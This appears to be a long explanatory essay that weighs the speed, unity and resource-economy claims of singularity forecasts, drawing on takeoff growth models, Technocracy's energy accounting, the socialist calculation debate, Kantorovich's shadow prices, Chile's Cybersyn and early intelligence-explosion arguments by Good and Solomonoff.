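# Whether a technological singularity would be fast, and whether it would produce a unified, resource-based civilisation

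## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

The technological singularity is a proposed point at which machines that improve machines far surpass human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its current name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

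One ambitious forecast holds that AI will pass human ability and move far beyond it within months or a few years, that the world will then come under one decision-making order, and that this order will distribute energy and materials directly, without money or markets. The forecast combines a claim about speed (how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it), a claim about unity (how many independent powers remain afterwards) and a claim about resources (how goods reach the people who use them). Each claim needs its own evidence. A growth model that points to rapid change usually has no term for governments or prices, so it cannot be used by itself to predict what kind of civilisation would follow.

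### Human level and beyond

Judging how fast a singularity would be requires a starting point and an end point. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people, but definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists, among the definitions that forecasters use, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and assesses each with adapted human psychological tests. It scores OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 per cent and its successor GPT-5 at 57 per cent, with zero for both on storing new long-term memories. *From AGI to ASI*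 (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard, roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

The same system can therefore pass under one definition and fail under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute that arose when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. People largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

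The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A program that beats every human at Go does not qualify, because it excels only at Go. Genewein and colleagues set a very high standard, under which a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It might also consist of millions of copies working in parallel. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises Bostrom's own scheme, which also allows for a collective of smaller intellects, as well as minds that are simply faster than ours and minds that are better in kind, as human thought is better than a dog's. The number of minds in a superintelligence therefore does not determine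 the number of powers in the world.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As *Superintelligence 6* explains, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a "soft takeoff" as roughly the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. If the original took about a century, a soft takeoff would last between one and ten years. That is moderate on Bostrom's scale, though most people living through it would probably consider it very fast.

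A claim that takeoff would be fast needs a number, along with the start and end points used to measure it. Someone who measures from the median human level to the Google DeepMind bar will report a longer takeoff than someone who starts at expert level and stops soon after, even if both watched the same events.

### Three senses of "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Most confusion about AI comes from three of them.

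Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded", because people have no good way to foresee what much greater minds will do. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the example that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Anyone who holds strictly that nothing past the singularity is predictable cannot also predict that it will lead to a unified civilisation without money. Vinge was less strict, and thought people could still make guesses about a posthuman world (a world of beings whose capacities far exceed those of present humans) by thinking about what such minds would be like.

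An intelligence explosion is a mechanism driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The term goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement. The definition doesn't specify how long this would take, since a feedback loop can run slowly or stall after a few rounds.

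In the mathematical sense, a singularity is a point where a quantity in an equation becomes infinite, which happens at a finite date in some growth equations. Genewein and colleagues list this meaning in their glossary next to a looser one, the endpoint of any unbounded rapid takeoff, and remark that people commonly say "singularity" even for growth that never becomes infinite. Sandberg complained that the overlap between meanings had led some readers to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. That dismissal is too quick, because neither Vinge's horizon nor Good's feedback loop requires anything to become infinite.

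Mixing the senses can also produce forecasts that contradict themselves. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay, Yudkowsky considered a forecaster who extends today's smooth curve of computer progress to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast conflicts with both a strict horizon, which rules out such predictions, and an intelligence explosion, which would bend the curve sharply upwards once machines did the research.

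### The growth law

Much of the recent arithmetic about speed starts from a single equation. Let A stand for some measure of AI capability and t for time:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the rate at which capability grows. On the right, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r, the returns parameter, sets how strongly present capability raises the rate of further improvement. Ord (2026) describes the cases in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. At r = 0, capability grows linearly. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. At r = 1, growth is exponential, so each doubling takes as long as the last. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

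A worked example makes the difference plain. Start with A = 1 and k = 1. For any r other than 1, the solution is

A(t) = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r))

With r = 0.5, the solution is (1 + t/2)², which reaches 2.25 after one unit of time. With r = 1, it is the exponential e^t, which reaches about 2.72 in the same time. With r = 2, it is 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
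|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

Halfway through, the three paths are still fairly close together. When r is only slightly above 1, the path is even harder to distinguish from an exponential. With r = 1.1, capability after one unit is 2.87, against 2.72 for the exponential, and measurement noise could easily hide the difference. But by t = 5 the path with r = 1.1 has reached 1,024, compared with 148 for the exponential, and it reaches infinity at t = 10.

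The exponent r determines the shape of the growth, but its timing also depends on k. With r = 2 and k = 0.01 per year, modelled capability becomes infinite after a century. With r = 0.5 and k = 10 per year, capability multiplies 36-fold in the first year, although its percentage growth rate falls the whole time. Evidence that growth would be faster than exponential therefore doesn't settle whether it would be fast, or vice versa.

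Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real infinity, and Sandberg found few if any who thought one plausible. The model must fail before the date at which it predicts infinity, when something it leaves out limits growth, such as a shortage of chips or energy, or a ceiling on capability. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply exponentially until they run short of food, so their full growth curve is S-shaped.

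Ord argues that such a model can still be a good one over a limited range, and the table shows why. If the law with r = 2 broke down at t = 0.99, capability would already have grown a hundredfold. If the ceiling were only three times the starting level, the law would fail at about t = 0.67, and the result would be a respectable spurt of progress. The equation does not determine where the ceiling is, so that information has to come from another source.

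### One world order, and an economy without money

The claim about unity has a standard term, "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays nearly invisible. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government in the ordinary sense, if all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values. The inhabitants of a singleton can still pursue conflicting goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do.

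In a multipolar outcome, by contrast, several independent powers persist, whether human or artificial. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor achieve complete world domination. An actor with such a lead could use it to create a singleton, but might choose not to. States could also create a singleton by treaty without any of them ever having been far ahead.

"Resource-based economy" is the industrial designer Jacque Fresco's term. *Designing the Future* (Fresco, 2007) describes a society in which everyone can get what they need without paying, bartering or going into debt. The planet's resources belong to all its inhabitants in common. The first step is a technical survey, in which planners add up the housing, food, water, health care, transport and education that the global population needs and compare the total with what the planet can supply.

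Fresco's proposal is worldwide from the start, so it already assumes some of the unity being claimed. If one survey and one plan cover the whole Earth, some body has to decide between two regions that want the same copper. The economic core of the idea is narrower. It is to allocate energy and materials directly instead of through prices, which a single country or city could attempt. Whether advanced AI favours planning over markets is a question about this core, separate from whether the whole world would adopt it.

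### How the claims come apart

Suppose three companies in two countries all reach AGI within the same fortnight, and all have superintelligence by the end of the summer. Most people would call that a rapid takeoff. But each company has its own data centres and the protection of a government with an army, and none can shut the others down, so the outcome is multipolar. Sandberg drew a related distinction between the pace of a singularity, which might be fast or slow, and its scope, which might be one small group or the whole economy.

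If a democratic world republic formed by treaty over a hundred years, and its parliament kept the peace and collected taxes but let people buy and sell as they liked, it would be a singleton with markets. It would not need any machine cleverer than its makers. Advanced AI would also leave open whether the economy used markets. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that superintelligences would form enormous collectives with extreme internal cooperation, and also possible that diverse specialists would organise themselves through market-like competition.

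A planned economy could arrive slowly and in one place. A country might spend fifty years replacing prices with computed allocations, industry by industry, while its neighbours kept trading. Bostrom touches on this when he notes that, in a world of many states, competitors might overtake one that had adopted a ruinous economic system, and that more flourishing societies nearby could inspire its citizens to reform it. His remark assumes that states can choose different economic systems, but it isn't evidence that a moneyless one would work.

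These cases show that the claims are logically independent, which matters when estimating the probability of the whole forecast. If, for illustration, each claim had an even chance of being true and none affected the others, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. But the claims may well affect one another. Most obviously, speed could affect unity, because a fast process magnifies a small lead. A project three months ahead of its rival is about 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles twice a month. Ord accordingly counts a greater likelihood of winner-take-all competition among the dangers of recursive self-improvement.

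## Planning by resources instead of money, from the 1920s to the 1990s

The idea of running an economy on physical quantities is much older than Fresco's books. During the First World War, governments directed whole industries by order. In 1919 the Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath proposed that a peacetime socialist economy could also plan "in kind", counting tonnes and hours without converting them into money. Engineers in North America soon developed a more detailed scheme that measured everything in energy.

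### Energy accounting

Howard Scott led the Technocracy movement, which grew out of a study he and other engineers began around 1919. The movement became widely known during the Depression. Its textbook, the *Technocracy Study Course*, appeared in 1934 without named authors, though readers usually credit much of it to M. King Hubbert, the geophysicist later known for forecasting a peak in American oil production. Lesson 21, which the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010) reproduces, begins by claiming that wages could distribute output as long as output rose only when people worked more hours. Once machines raise output while hours fall, the lesson claims, wages can no longer buy what the factories make.

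In the Technocrats' alternative, a body called Continental Control decides how much energy North America can use over the next two years. It subtracts the energy needed for new plant, roads, houses, hospitals, schools, local transport and the care of children, treating this as overhead that isn't charged to individuals. Adults share the remainder equally. The lesson's example is 100,000 kilogram-calories per person per day, or about 116 kilowatt-hours.

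Each adult receives this share as energy certificates, which only the named holder can use and which expire at the end of the two years. The expiry date prevents saving, which the Technocrats disliked because people who save their money may stop buying, and factories then slow down. The limit to a named holder prevents trading, which they disliked because some people will accumulate enough money to buy control of the whole system.

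Planners then calculate the energy needed to make each good by dividing the energy used in production by the number of items produced. If making 25,000 pairs of shoes takes 500,000 kilowatt-hours a month, including the energy used to prepare the leather, each pair takes 20 kilowatt-hours. At the shop, the buyer signs a certificate and a clerk deducts that amount. In an example from *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938), a man buys a pair of size 11 shoes for 23 units, which reduces his balance from 13,090 to 13,067. The certificate also records the item, the time and the buyer's job, so that headquarters can see each day what people are consuming and adjust production to match. The lesson compares this to the instrument panel of a power station. If people spend only three-quarters of their allowance, production falls accordingly and the unused coal stays in the ground.

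The scheme therefore responds to consumers, within limits that the planners set. But a good's energy price changes only when its production process changes. If two coats each cost 50 units and one is made from a fibre in short supply, the price gives buyers no reason to choose the other, so the scarce coat sells out and somebody has to ration it. The Technocrats expected this to matter little, because they thought an adult's allowance would probably exceed what that person wanted to consume. Fezer stated that the certificate was not applicable to a society under scarcity. That is a large exception, because deciding between uses is hardest when there isn't enough for all of them.

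Technocracy also included a form of government, modelled on the engineering side of the Bell Telephone system, where some 300,000 people kept the network running and superiors appointed and promoted their subordinates. Nobody would elect the people who ran the continent's industries. The lesson cites Ohm's law, which holds regardless of a chief engineer's rank, but nobody can use that law to decide how much of the energy budget should go to hospitals.

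### Fresco and the computers

Fresco kept the physical survey and the rejection of money but dropped the certificates. *Looking Forward* (1969), which he wrote with Kenneth Keyes, imagines a future in which a central computer complex called Corcen gathers information and coordinates production. In his later books, sensors monitor farms, factories and inventories. Computers use the data to adjust irrigation, output and deliveries, taking over the routine decisions that managers and traders now make.

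People would settle larger questions by the scientific method. Fresco illustrates this by comparing cars with lifts. Road accidents killed 43,200 people in the United States in 2005, yet lifts carry millions of people every day without colliding, because their design prevents it. He wanted engineers to remove war, hunger and poverty in the same way. The comparison works well for problems where almost everyone agrees on the goal, such as preventing collisions. It is less helpful when people must choose between goals, as when a town wants both a hospital lift and a footbridge but has enough steel for only one.

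### Why Mises thought planners needed prices

The economist Ludwig von Mises had already raised this difficulty, which economists now call the calculation problem, in his 1920 paper *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. He conceded that a socialist state could hand out coupons for consumer goods and let people swap them. If five cigarettes regularly exchanged for one cigar, the planners would learn something about what people wanted. The state could even keep money for such exchanges.

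His objection concerned production goods, meaning the machines, ore and half-finished parts used to make other things. If the state owns all of them, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. Mises gave the example of a proposed railway. Building it takes labour, iron, coal and machinery, and running it will make some goods cheaper to transport. Even planners who know all these quantities cannot subtract tonnes of iron from hours of labour. They need a common unit that reflects what each input could have achieved elsewhere. A railway company in a market economy adds up both the costs and the savings in money.

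Mises rejected labour time as the unit because an hour of skilled work is not equivalent to an hour of simple work, and because counting hours leaves out raw materials. Energy has a similar defect, since two production processes can use the same amount of energy while one requires far more copper.

He allowed two exceptions. A household can manage without calculation because one person can survey everything it does, and an economy in which nothing ever changed could keep repeating the arrangement it had inherited from the market. Everywhere else, he concluded, socialism would abolish rational economy. His argument shows only that planners need a common measure of what production goods are worth. He assumed that only a market could supply one.

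### A plan with two resources

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found another way to get such a measure. In 1939 he published a method of what is now called linear programming, which finds the best combination of activities when each one uses resources in fixed proportions and the supply of each resource is limited.

Suppose a small planned economy has 100 units of energy and 80 of steel. A house needs 4 of energy and 2 of steel, and a vehicle needs 2 of energy and 4 of steel. The planners value a house at 5 and a vehicle at 4. If h is the number of houses and v the number of vehicles, they want to make 5h + 4v as large as possible while keeping to

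4h + 2v ≤ 100 (energy)

2h + 4v ≤ 80 (steel)

Building only houses exhausts the energy and leaves steel over, while building only vehicles does the opposite. The best plan uses up both resources.

| Plan | Energy used | Steel used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 houses, no vehicles | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| No houses, 20 vehicles | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 houses, 10 vehicles | 100 | 80 | 140 |

If the planners had one more unit of energy, the value of their best plan would rise from 140 to 141 (if fractions of a house are allowed). One more unit of steel instead would raise it to 140.5. The increase from one more unit of a scarce resource is called its shadow price, which here is 1 for energy and 0.5 for steel.

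These prices also show that no better plan exists. The resources in a house are worth (4 × 1) + (2 × 0.5) = 5, and those in a vehicle are worth (2 × 1) + (4 × 0.5) = 4, so each product is worth exactly as much as the resources in it. The whole stock is worth (100 × 1) + (80 × 0.5) = 140, so no combination of houses and vehicles made from it can be worth more.

The arithmetic has produced numbers that behave like prices, although nobody in this economy has bought or sold anything. If an engineer proposes a bridge that needs 3 units of energy and 6 of steel, its resources are worth 6 at these shadow prices, so the planners should approve it only if they value it at more than 6. Mises wanted this kind of comparison for his railway. Counting energy alone would have misled the planners, because a vehicle uses half as much energy as a house, but its resources are worth four-fifths as much once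 steel is included. A planned economy can abolish money as something people hold and spend, but to use scarce resources well, it will need something close to prices in its accounts.

The other lesson is that linear programming derives resource prices from the values planners assign to final goods, here 5 for a house and 4 for a vehicle, but can't produce those values itself. If the two values are swapped, the best plan is still 20 houses and 10 vehicles, now worth 130, but the shadow price of energy falls to 0.5 and that of steel doubles to 1, although no mine, furnace or factory has changed. If instead a house is worth 5 and a vehicle 12, the best plan is 20 vehicles and no houses, and 60 units of energy go unused.

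In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) called these prices "objectively-determined valuations". They are objective in that anyone who solves the same problem will get the same numbers, but the numbers depend on the chosen goal. He hoped they would let a planned economy leave many decisions to local managers, since managers who knew the right prices would make choices that suited the whole plan. In practice, he said, the authorities judged local managers by actual prices, which were hard to replace. A region that adopted the better prices on its own would clash with its neighbours.

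### A scarcity index

Peter Joseph, a film-maker who took up Fresco's idea, later tried to answer the calculation problem without prices. *Peter Joseph on Economic Calculation in Resource-Based Economics* describes a website where anyone can propose a product and others can improve it. Software tests each design for durability, replaceable parts, standard components, ease of recycling and suitability for automated production. Automated factories then make the approved designs, and people collect many of the goods from something like a library.

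Two measures are meant to replace prices. The first is a scarcity score for each material, from 1 (most scarce) to 100 (least scarce). At 50, use matches natural regeneration. If copper's score falls below 50, the software searches for other conductive metals, compares their scarcity and efficiency, and suggests a substitute to the designer. The second measure is "labour complexity", which counts the stages in a production process. A chair moulded from plastic in one step scores lower than one assembled from several materials.

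This would help a designer choose between copper and aluminium for a cable, but it doesn't help much when hospitals and telephone makers both want the remaining copper and neither has a good substitute. The score depends on how much copper there is and how fast people use it, but a shadow price also depends on what each competing use is worth. In the example above, swapping the values of houses and vehicles doubled the shadow price of steel. Joseph's score for steel would not have changed, because the stock and the rate of use stayed the same.

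His design tests have the same problem. A more durable phone may need more material and be harder to recycle, so someone has to decide how much durability is worth. People can't derive that decision from the laws of nature, although those laws do determine how long a hinge will last. Joseph nevertheless says that "everyone and no one" programs the system, because the laws of nature supply its rules.

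### Computing the whole plan

For decades, much of the argument was about whether anyone could do the calculations for a real economy, which has millions of products. Early in the twentieth century, the Italian economists Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a set of simultaneous equations could describe the best allocation in a socialist economy. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that solving thousands of such equations was impossible in practice.

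Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, answered them in 1936–37 by proposing to copy the market. A planning board would set prices for production goods, and managers would take these as given and keep their costs down. The board would raise the price of any good in shortage and lower the price of any in surplus until supply matched demand. It would find the right prices by trial and error, without writing down the equations. Because the proposal relied on prices throughout, it did little to show that planning in kind could work.

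Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought his answer could be much shorter, because a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as an old computing device that works slowly and overshoots, and whose every correction makes some people richer and others poorer. But he did not want to abolish it. Some economies might be too complex for any computer, and consumers in socialist countries already bought their goods in shops, so planners would still have to check their forecasts against actual sales. He thought computers would be most valuable for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide and planners could calculate future shadow prices instead.

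"Less than a second" was optimistic for 1967. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, worked out how long the job would take for the roughly 10 million products of the Soviet economy. They wanted the total labour that goes into each good, including the labour in its ingredients. If a loaf takes 0.1 hours of baking and half a kilogram of flour, and each kilogram of flour takes 0.2 hours, the loaf contains 0.2 hours of labour. The difficulty is that production runs in circles, since mining coal takes steel and making steel takes coal. Every good therefore needs an equation of the form

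labour in good i = direct labour + labour in each input

and the computer has to solve all 10 million together.

By the standard textbook method, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of products. The calculation would have taken about 1.5 million years on a fast computer of the mid-1980s, running 200 million instructions per second. A method that starts from a guess and improves it over 20 rounds cuts this to about three years. A typical product also uses perhaps 100 direct inputs out of a possible 10 million, so the computer can skip the empty entries in the table of inputs, which reduces the running time to 17 minutes on the same machine.

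These figures rebut the objection that this kind of calculation needs too much computing power, and computers have since become faster. The hardware was the same in all three cases, so most of the improvement came from better algorithms. Planners can solve these equations to find how much steel, coal and everything else they must produce to deliver a given list of final goods. The resulting plan is balanced, meaning that no factory runs short of inputs, but the calculation doesn't show whether a different list would have been better. Finding the best plan is a harder problem, and Kantorovich warned that it becomes harder still when decisions are indivisible, such as whether to build a dam, or when costs don't rise in proportion to output.

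Cottrell and Cockshott also kept a kind of market for consumer goods. Workers would receive labour certificates, and a marketing authority would raise or lower the price of each good until it sold out without queues. If shirts containing one hour of labour sold for certificates worth an hour and a half, the next plan would include more shirts. People's purchases would supply some of the values that had to be assumed in the houses-and-vehicles example.

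### Knowledge, incentives and values

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no one ever has all the information needed to find the best economic plan, though he accepted that if one mind did, finding it would be a matter of logic. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine stands idle on Thursdays or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these things, but the statistics that reach a planning office omit them because the figures combine items that differ in location and quality.

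Hayek thought that prices let people use one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes or someone discovers a new use for tin, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it or switch to something else. Very few of them need to know what happened. He added that even a single mind with all the facts would have to attach a number to each resource, one that "cannot be derived from any property possessed by that particular thing". This applies to energy certificates, since the energy used to make a thing doesn't change when someone finds a better use for it.

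Some later historians of the debate hold that Lange and his critics were talking past each other. Cottrell and Cockshott attribute this reading above all to the economist Don Lavoie. It holds that planners could not write down the equations, however many there were, because technologies and tastes keep changing and people discover the relevant facts by competing. Cottrell and Cockshott disagree, and suggest collecting the data through cheap personal computers in every enterprise, with a standard code for each product.

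Faster computers and networks answer part of Hayek's objection, because they can carry far more local detail than the statistics of 1945, and sooner. But they can only transmit what somebody records. A stock system can count the bolts in a warehouse, but it won't show that the foreman could manage with half as many if he rearranged the work, particularly if he hasn't yet had a reason to think about it.

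He may also have a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the steelworks in the earlier example can supply 80 units but reports 70 to get an easier target. The computer will then correctly calculate the best plan for 70 units, which is worth 135 instead of 140. Hayek raised this kind of objection against Lange in 1940. As Jacek Kochanowicz summarises it in a foreword to the essay by Mises, the scheme would need an army of controllers to check the managers' figures, and it gave the managers no clear motive to be honest or to look for cheaper methods. Kantorovich, who had every reason to defend mathematical planning, agreed that it depended on giving people a personal interest in supplying correct and complete information, and said that building such a system was "not an easy job either". Computers can help auditors spot suspicious figures, but managers would still have a reason to supply false ones.

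More computing power does not settle what a plan should aim for. Lange suggested maximising the growth of national income, but national income adds up different goods at their prices, so someone must already have valued them. Kantorovich admitted that his models described production better than they described what consumers wanted, which made it hard to choose the right goal. Purchases can reveal how much people want shirts, as in Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme, but they are a poor guide to the value of a public park or of electricity for people not yet born. Cottrell and Cockshott cite a tidal barrage across the Severn estuary in Britain, where critics objected that the official assessment discounted the future so heavily that almost free power in thirty years' time barely counted. A different discount rate could reverse the decision, and calculating costs cannot settle which rate is fair.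 Cottrell and Cockshott would leave such choices to democratic politics.

### Chile's Cybersyn

The best-known attempt to manage a national economy by computer took place in Chile under Salvador Allende, a socialist who won the presidency in 1970. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other important industries, and it needed a way to run them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who specialised in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations. According to Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, Beer arrived in November 1971 and designed a system around the equipment the country could spare, including 400 unused telex machines and time on one mainframe computer.

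Factories were to send in production figures by telex every day. Statistical software on the mainframe would check them for unusual changes, such as a sudden fall in output, and warn the factory. If the factory did not fix the problem within a set time, the warning would go to the next level of management. Beer hoped this would give the government control without taking away the factories' independence. The plans also included a simulator for testing economic policies and a futuristic operations room where officials would study the results.

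The telex network was the most useful part. In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike that threatened to bring down the government. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open and to send fuel, raw materials and the remaining trucks where they were most needed, exchanging about 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is more sceptical in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). He points out that the strike ended in a political compromise that brought generals into the cabinet, and that the messages made no use of the forecasting software or of cybernetic principles. The network gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but telegrams could have done much the same.

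The rest of the project achieved less. The forecasting software ran, but its warnings arrived too late to be much use, so busy managers had little reason to keep sending in figures. The staff alerted the factory and the central agency at the same time, which removed the grace period meant to protect the factories' independence. The team built some economic models, but Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker consulted them. The screens in the operations room showed slides of charts that graphic designers had drawn by hand. On 11 September 1973 the armed forces overthrew Allende, and the project ended with his government.

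Cybersyn doesn't prove that computers can plan an economy, though admirers sometimes present it as proof. Unlike Kantorovich's method, it wasn't designed to compute how much each factory should make or to compare one use of steel with another, and Chile kept money and prices throughout. Shalizi likens the finished design to a manager's dashboard, which displays key figures and flags the ones that look wrong. Cybersyn's failure isn't good evidence against planning either, because the team had less than two years and very little computing power, and the government faced strikes at home and an undeclared American financial blockade. The project might not have succeeded even without its violent end, since Flores himself came to think that the finished system could not deal with inflation, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit.

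The shortage of computing power would be easy to fix today. Shalizi notes that a phone could now run the forecasting software. But the figures would still be worthless if managers falsified them to hide their problems, and somebody would still have to find another supplier after a warning.

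## The intelligence-explosion argument from 1958 to 2010 and the case against it

While economists argued over whether computers could plan an economy, a few mathematicians were considering what would happen once computers could help design their successors. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence long and gives no date or mechanism. Vinge thought von Neumann was probably referring to ordinary progress rather than to greater-than-human intelligence.

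Von Neumann came closer to a mechanism in his work on automata that build other automata, which he began in the late 1940s. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recount in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), he argued that a machine below some critical size can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that size, machines could build successors more complex than themselves, and the process could become "explosive". He never defined this kind of complexity precisely, so he couldn't say what the critical size was.

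### Good's argument

I. J. Good connected the explosion to intelligence. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an explosion would then clearly follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than any science had advanced before, not that anything would become infinite.

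He also had a reason to think that machines would not stay at the human level for long. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but spent only about a million of them on creatures in human form. He concluded that the main task was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would follow at many times the expense, and one with a baby Newton's for only slightly more. This argument assumes that the steps that took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers, which is doubtful, because computers could do arithmetic better than any human long before they could see as well as a lizard.

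Good's best-known version appeared in 1965. Set out as numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

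Getting from step 4 to step 5 requires assumptions that Good did not state. A machine that can design a better one may improve on itself only slightly, and may work no faster than its own designers did. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its maker, yet none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Or suppose that every gain is 10 per cent but each design takes twice as long as the last, starting at one year. After 31 years, the newest machine is only 61 per cent better than the first. Yudkowsky later framed the problem in terms of the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by applying its intelligence to improvement.

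Good's predicted dates were also wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. These errors are a reason to doubt his judgement of when the process would start, but they aren't evidence about how fast it would go afterwards.

### Doublings that pile up before a fixed date

One way to fill the gap in Good's argument is to assume that faster machines do research faster. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) quotes a short version of this argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that machines as able as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of research in one calendar year and the following two in six months.

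| Doubling | Time it takes | Time left before the four-year mark | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours | 1,024 times |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | about 1 million times |

The total never passes four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4. Speed after t years is 4/(4 − t), which follows the growth law with r = 2.

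By the 20th doubling, the machines would have to design, manufacture and install new processors in two minutes. Even a short fixed delay changes the result. If making the chips takes three months in every round, successive doublings take 27, 15, 9 and 6 months, and they keep getting shorter but always take more than three. Growth approaches four doublings a year, a 16-fold annual increase. That would be extremely fast, but it is exponential and never reaches infinity. Ord shows that, in general, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, the time taken by one round of the loop, falls towards zero.

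The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a fuller model eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

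In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and the same amount of money adds more of them when computing is cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 per year, so that the cost halves every four years with the original number of researchers and every two years with twice as many.

An R of 1 means spending enough each year to buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has. He calculated that c would then become infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. A budget one hundredth the size makes the wait less than five times as long, because the falling price of computing offsets most of the cut.

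Solomonoff then put in rough prices, guessing that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, 10,000 machines, his figure for the whole field, would cost $100 billion. If costs kept halving every four years, the same machines would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and the infinity arrives around 2036, provided someone has written the software by 2025. Solving his equations for this case gives a community that takes almost ten years to grow tenfold, and only about one more year to grow tenfold again.

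He took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years very likely. That still requires strong assumptions. He assumed that machines could fully replace human researchers, and that twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast, without duplicating one another's work. He also assumed that money could always buy more machines at the going price, with no wait for a chip factory, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. Earlier falls in cost had depended on new inventions, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he admitted that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow.

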